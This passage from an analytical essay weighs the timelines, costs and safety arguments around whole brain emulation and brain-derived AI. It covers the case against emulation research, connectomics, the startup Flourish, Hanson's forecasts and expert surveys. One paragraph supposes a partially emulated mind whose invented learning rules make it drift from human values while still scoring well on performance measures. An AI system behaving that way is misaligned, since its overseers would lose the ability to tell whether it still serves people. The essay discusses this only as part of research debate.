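The length of the gap depends on how separate the faculties are. Suppose copying a human brain requires solving ten problems, one for each faculty, and researchers work on all ten at once. Suppose also that the solution times are independent and exponentially distributed, with an average of 20 years. A problem still unsolved after 30 years will then take another 20 years on average, just as it would have at the start.

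When $k$ problems remain, the average wait for the next solution is $20/k$ years. The first solution therefore takes $20/10 = 2$ years on average, and all ten take

$$20\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 59 \text{ years}.$$

Researchers solve five of the ten problems in about 13 years, and the last one takes another 20 years after the other nine are solved. After the first 20 years, they have almost certainly solved at least one problem, but the chance that they have solved all ten is only about 1%.

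All ten faculties in this example are equally hard to copy. The first solution comes early because any of the ten counts. A laboratory that has to copy vision specifically should still expect to wait 20 years. The gap also depends on luck varying between problems. If each took exactly 20 years, researchers would solve all ten at the same time.

A single obstacle that blocks all ten problems would greatly narrow the gap only if it accounted for most of the difficulty. Suppose the obstacle takes 20 years on average to overcome, and each problem then takes one more year on average. The first solution arrives after 20.1 years and the last after about 22.9, so the gap shrinks from 57 years to less than three. If each problem still took 20 years after the obstacle was gone, every solution would arrive 20 years later and the gap would stay at 57.

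The rules by which synapses slowly change are the most likely obstacle of this kind. They wouldn't delay a copy of the visual system whose synapses stay fixed, so that copy might arrive well before the rest. But if those rules are the hardest part of emulation and the cortex learns in a fairly uniform way, the faculties that depend on learning might all arrive at about the same time, not long before a whole emulation.

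### Brain-derived AI as a by-product

Research on emulation could also lead to a different kind of strong AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that work towards whole brain emulation would teach researchers a lot about how brain circuits process information, and that developers might use this knowledge to build brain-derived AI before anyone could copy a whole brain. Developers of brain-derived AI can use the parts they understand and invent the rest, whereas an emulation needs every important part of the brain to work roughly as it does in a person.

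Bostrom saw this as a reason to be cautious about promoting emulation on safety grounds. A copied person would at least start with human motives. Brain-derived AI might lack those motives and have a design that its builders didn't properly understand, so promoting emulation could lead to an especially dangerous kind of AI.

Byrnes also thinks that by the time researchers understand the brain well enough to emulate it, they will understand it well enough to build brain-derived AI, and that somebody will probably build that AI first. Emulation might then take years longer, because the efficient way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip could differ from the way neurons run them. In that case, engineers would have to translate the accountant's memories into a new format, perhaps losing some of them, a step that a newly built AI would not need.

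He does see one way for emulation to catch up. If researchers had complete human connectomes in storage before they worked out the brain's algorithms, the two technologies might nearly tie. With enough effort, secrecy and luck, emulation could even come first by a year or two.

### The case against emulation research

By 2026, some people who expect superhuman AI to wipe out humanity had extended Bostrom's worry into a case against emulation research in general. They accept that a finished emulation would be valuable. An emulated person could think faster, improve their own mind, and perhaps protect humanity from more dangerous kinds of AI. Their objection is to what happens before the emulation is finished:

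1. Researchers will be able to emulate parts or aspects of the brain well before they can emulate all of it.
2. If they are anywhere near a whole emulation, those partial emulations will contain some of what makes human brains so capable.
3. AI developers will get hold of this work and fill the gaps with trained components.
4. The result will be more capable AI without human values, which makes extinction more likely.
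5. Most emulation projects that make progress will stop partway.
6. Therefore, emulation research does more harm than good by default.

On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problems is worse than solving none.

The argument uses "partial emulation" so broadly that the term covers an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and even the tools for making one. That makes the first premise easy to accept. Real research has also produced partial results along the way, including a worm's wiring, a model of a fly's motion detectors, and a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. One can imagine a project that instead spends 95% of its time designing a scanner, learns nothing about brains, and then gets all its data at once, but research has not gone that way.

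The second premise is more doubtful. AI companies are improving their models quickly without copying brains, so it isn't obvious that they need anything from emulation research. Opponents of the research reply that people who want an emulated person to rescue humanity must think human brains can do something important that AI can't. If so, emulation researchers will have to get that ability into a computer, and AI developers could take it before the emulation is finished.

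The reply works against anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but less well against someone who wants them for their values. An emulated accountant might be no cleverer than existing AI and still be worth having because it cares about people. A company that only wants more capable models might gain little from a project to copy that concern.

The third premise relies on an analogy with AI safety research. Opponents of emulation say that people trying to make AI safe have published ideas that mainly made it more powerful. They don't claim that AI developers have taken much from neuroscience so far, because they think neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much worth taking. That may be true, but it means the past offers little direct evidence for the premise.

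The fourth has better evidence. Training can produce a component that does its job differently from the brain, as happened with some versions of the fly's motion detectors. If researchers filled the gaps in an emulated accountant this way, it might behave normally for 30 seconds and then drift away from human thinking as its invented learning rules took effect. As long as it did good work, it would score well on a measure of performance, whether or not it still cared about the things the original did.

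The fifth premise depends on how the problems are related. In the example with ten independent problems, researchers spend about 57 of the 59 years with some problems solved and others not. In the version with a shared obstacle, that period lasts less than three years. Researchers working on emulation would then be much less likely to run out of money or patience after producing something dangerous but before finishing, though developers of brain-derived AI would also need less time to finish.

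### Three ways around the danger

Supporters of emulation might avoid the problem by copying a brain without trying to understand it. They could scan every atom, run the result, and destroy all their work if it failed. Opponents reply that this would take more resources than anyone has. Every proposal that makes emulation look practical simplifies its model of some part of the brain, which requires knowing something about how that part works. A laboratory that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which somebody else could then enlarge and train.

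Another possibility is a frozen emulation, which leaves out the slow rules so that there is no human learning algorithm to steal. Opponents doubt that it would be worth making, because a person who lasts for a minute would be about as useful as a language model, and language models already exist. They are probably right about office work. A frozen emulation might still be useful for studying the brain, but it could never learn or improve itself, and those abilities are why opponents value a finished emulation.

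The project could also work in secret until it had a complete emulation, though its size makes that hard. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak, including those who build the 16,000 microscopes. Some would eventually leave for other jobs and take what they had learned with them, and even the news that a method works can help a competitor.

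### Mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes agrees that a project to build a complete human emulation would probably do harm. He still supports connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, because he thinks it would reveal much more about human drives than about human intelligence.

A wiring map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned and much less about how it learned, just as the numbers in a trained AI model don't include the training program. Neuroscientists have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, so Byrnes expects a map of the whole cortex to add little that would help AI developers.

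Researchers would need centuries to work out the few thousand small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, at Byrnes's rate of about ten a year. A wiring map wouldn't explain the groups by itself, but it could show researchers which ones to study first.

Byrnes wants this knowledge to come before a full understanding of the cortex. If the cortex were understood first, developers would have an algorithm capable of human-level learning and no idea how to make it care about anyone. Emulations would have a similar problem, since a copy with an accurate cortex and a badly modelled hypothalamus might be as clever as the accountant but lack the accountant's conscience.

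Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Circuits in those structures might suggest better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training. Developers now often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which Marblestone and Payne think may change a model's behaviour without changing its underlying goals.

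Opponents of emulation research object less to connectomics than to projects that aim at a complete emulation, but they worry that a published mouse connectome could help someone copy the mouse's cortex, make it much larger and train it. They also distrust the idea of accepting slightly faster AI progress in return for safety, because they think people who made that trade before were usually wrong. Byrnes thinks this history justifies suspicion, but that each proposal still needs to be examined. He would accept a little acceleration for the sake of safety.

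The evidence from worms favours Byrnes on this narrower question. Researchers have had a map of a worm's wiring for forty years, but they haven't been able to work out from it how the worm learns. If emulation research does produce something dangerous that AI developers could use, it is more likely to come from measuring how synapses change, which is necessary for a complete emulation but not for a wiring map.

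### An estimate of one day

Djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make other AI arrive about a day sooner.

The estimate multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's share of AI progress. The memo lists 20 major innovations in AI and classes only two as strongly influenced by neuroscience: the original idea of neural networks, and convolutional networks, whose design drew on the visual cortex. Another five have a weak connection. The other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have none. Djbinder settles on 3% as a central estimate of neuroscience's current contribution, though he considers zero the most likely value. The second fraction is the investment's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which he puts at 7%. Together they give

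$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}.$$

His lower and upper estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The second fraction is uncertain, because elsewhere the memo puts the world's spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year. On that figure, $100 million would be 20% of the total, and the estimate would rise to about two days, which is still very short.

A bigger difficulty is that the estimate of a day is an average. Suppose the investment has a 0.2% chance of revealing an algorithm that brings strong AI forward by a year, and otherwise does nothing. The average speedup is again about 0.7 days. Opponents of emulation research are mostly talking about the rare project that succeeds, so they could accept djbinder's figure and keep their argument. Past innovations are also a poor guide to such a project, because nobody has ever had an accurate model of human learning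 to borrow from.

But the expected benefit is also small. Djbinder estimates that the same $100 million would bring whole brain emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because AI would later do most of the work much faster anyway. Whether the investment is worthwhile therefore depends on how much someone values getting emulation nine days sooner compared with having one day less to prepare for other AI.

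### Flourish

The startup Flourish is trying to build better AI by studying the brain's wiring. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2.5 billion and that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the $500 million round. Its founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer. The company plans to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that may be a repeating unit of the cortex. One of its neuroscientists has described the goal as discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

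According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Flourish wants to turn principles found in brains into new AI software that could run on existing or future chips. For example, most neurons aren't connected to one another, and each fires only when it receives enough input, whereas an ordinary AI model does a great deal of calculation for every piece of text. This is the kind of brain-derived AI that Bostrom expected, and Flourish has no plan to emulate anyone.

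The company's main selling point is energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, and djbinder's central estimate for one emulation is 20,000 of these chips. The emulated accountant would therefore need about 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much power as the original brain. A company that wants cheaper AI has almost no reason to copy a whole brain instead of learning from it.

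Flourish's $500 million investment round for brain-derived AI was also worth more than a decade of funding specifically for whole brain emulation, which Djbinder puts in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. This supports the claim that developers will pay for partial knowledge of the brain, but it doesn't show that the knowledge will be useful. Shortly before the deal closed, The Next Web reported that Flourish had no product and hadn't demonstrated a working model.

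SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish hopes for a breakthrough within five years and plans to release a model that "can learn continuously" on consumer devices. If such a model worked well because of something the company found in cortical columns, it would be good evidence that studying part of a brain can speed up other AI. If it worked well because of ordinary engineering, it would not be evidence for this. Failure within five years would be only slight evidence against the idea, since that is a short time for neuroscience.

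Even opponents of emulation say that if Flourish or another company had already worked out the brain's learning algorithm, emulation researchers would have few dangerous secrets left to reveal. It might then make sense to finish an emulation as quickly as possible.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

Ordinary AI may well arrive first, without any help from neuroscience. Hanson long expected whole brain emulation to come before other AI reached human level. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated people, which he thought might exist within about a century.

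Hanson compared emulation to moving old software to a new computer. When a program is too complicated to rewrite, engineers often write an emulator for the old machine and run the program on that. Human minds are the most complicated software we have, and in his view the cells that run them are much simpler. Emulation also depends on computers, scanners and models of cells, all of which people can improve step by step without a deep understanding of thought.

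For ordinary AI, Hanson relied on an informal survey. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. The typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole journey would take

$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}.$$

Hanson's question was sensible, because people usually know more about the past of their own field than about the future of other fields. But the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same speed and that each subfield advances separately. Neither assumption held for large language models, because the same kind of training improved translation, conversation, programming and mathematics together, and much faster than they had improved in the 20 years Hanson asked about.

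The calculation for ordinary AI therefore looks much weaker now, whether or not he is right that emulation is possible. For emulation to come first, trained AI would have to fail to reach strong AI for at least two more decades, because even optimistic forecasts put a human emulation in the late 2040s. Trained AI still has serious weaknesses, especially in learning from experience, so such a long delay is possible, but recent progress makes it seem unlikely.

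### What experts on digital minds expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be trained AI systems.

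Those answers are consistent if trained AI is far ahead of brain emulation. A respondent might be nearly certain that a perfect copy of the accountant would be conscious and much less sure about any language model, yet still expect a conscious language model first because they think nobody will copy an accountant for decades.

The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Most respondents (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that the second result may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close and greater uncertainty about when digital minds will arrive. They also warn that the sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously.

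The survey is only indirect evidence about strong AI, because a system could be conscious or very capable without being both. But it does suggest that people can see emulation as the surest route to an artificial mind without expecting it to be the fastest.

### Emulation after strong AI

If another kind of strong AI comes first, it could help build emulations, but djbinder expects this to take about a year or more. He estimates 7 to 20 months, assuming extremely capable AI that designs the experiments, analyses the images and writes the software almost instantly.

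Even then, researchers would have to grow at least two batches of neurons, one after the other, to work out the slow rules and then check them. They would then emulate a mouse, and a mistake there could add weeks or months. For the human scan, they would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would spend four or five days in chemical baths and under the microscope. Even with enough equipment to treat many blocks at once, preparing the whole brain would take several weeks.

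The equipment could cause a longer delay than the chemistry. The estimate allows two to four months for the human scan, which would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes if 16,000 need a year. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Strong AI might help build factories very quickly, but the factories would still need lasers, cameras and other parts from elsewhere.

A superintelligent machine might find a better way to scan. Djbinder is sceptical, because any method has to collect petabytes of data at a resolution of about 15 nanometres throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. The finest fMRI scans of living brains have a resolution of about 100 micrometres, several thousand times too coarse. X-rays can image preserved tissue finely enough without slicing it, but scanning a human brain at the speeds demonstrated so far would take millions of years.

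The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast. Djbinder thinks that six months is possible only if nearly everything works the first time, and that a careful project might also want to test its methods on monkeys. People who believe strong AI arrived in 2026 shouldn't expect emulations in 2027, because today's models can't yet do the scientific work the estimate depends on.

It is also unclear who would pay for an emulation. At $40,000 an hour, one running at one to five times human speed would cost 40 to 200 times as much for the same work as a professional who charges $200 an hour. Djbinder calculates that 1% of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 20 emulations, or thousands of copies of an ordinary AI model. An accounting firm would have no reason to choose the emulation. Someone who wanted to survive as software might, and so might a government that trusted a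 copied person more than a trained machine.

Emulation has a better chance of mattering if governments stop the development of more powerful AI for a while but allow work on emulation to continue. Suppose such a ban is equally likely to collapse in any month. If people expect it to last $D$ months on average, the chance that it outlasts a project of $T$ months is

$$e^{-T/D}.$$

A 12-month project has a 37% chance of finishing before a ban ends if such bans last one year on average, and an 82% chance if they last five. Djbinder gives a chance of about 1% that emulations will turn out to be useful for safety and that countries will also agree on a ban. Opponents of emulation research would also object to the exemption, because they think a laboratory working out how a human brain learns is doing the research that the ban is supposed to stop.
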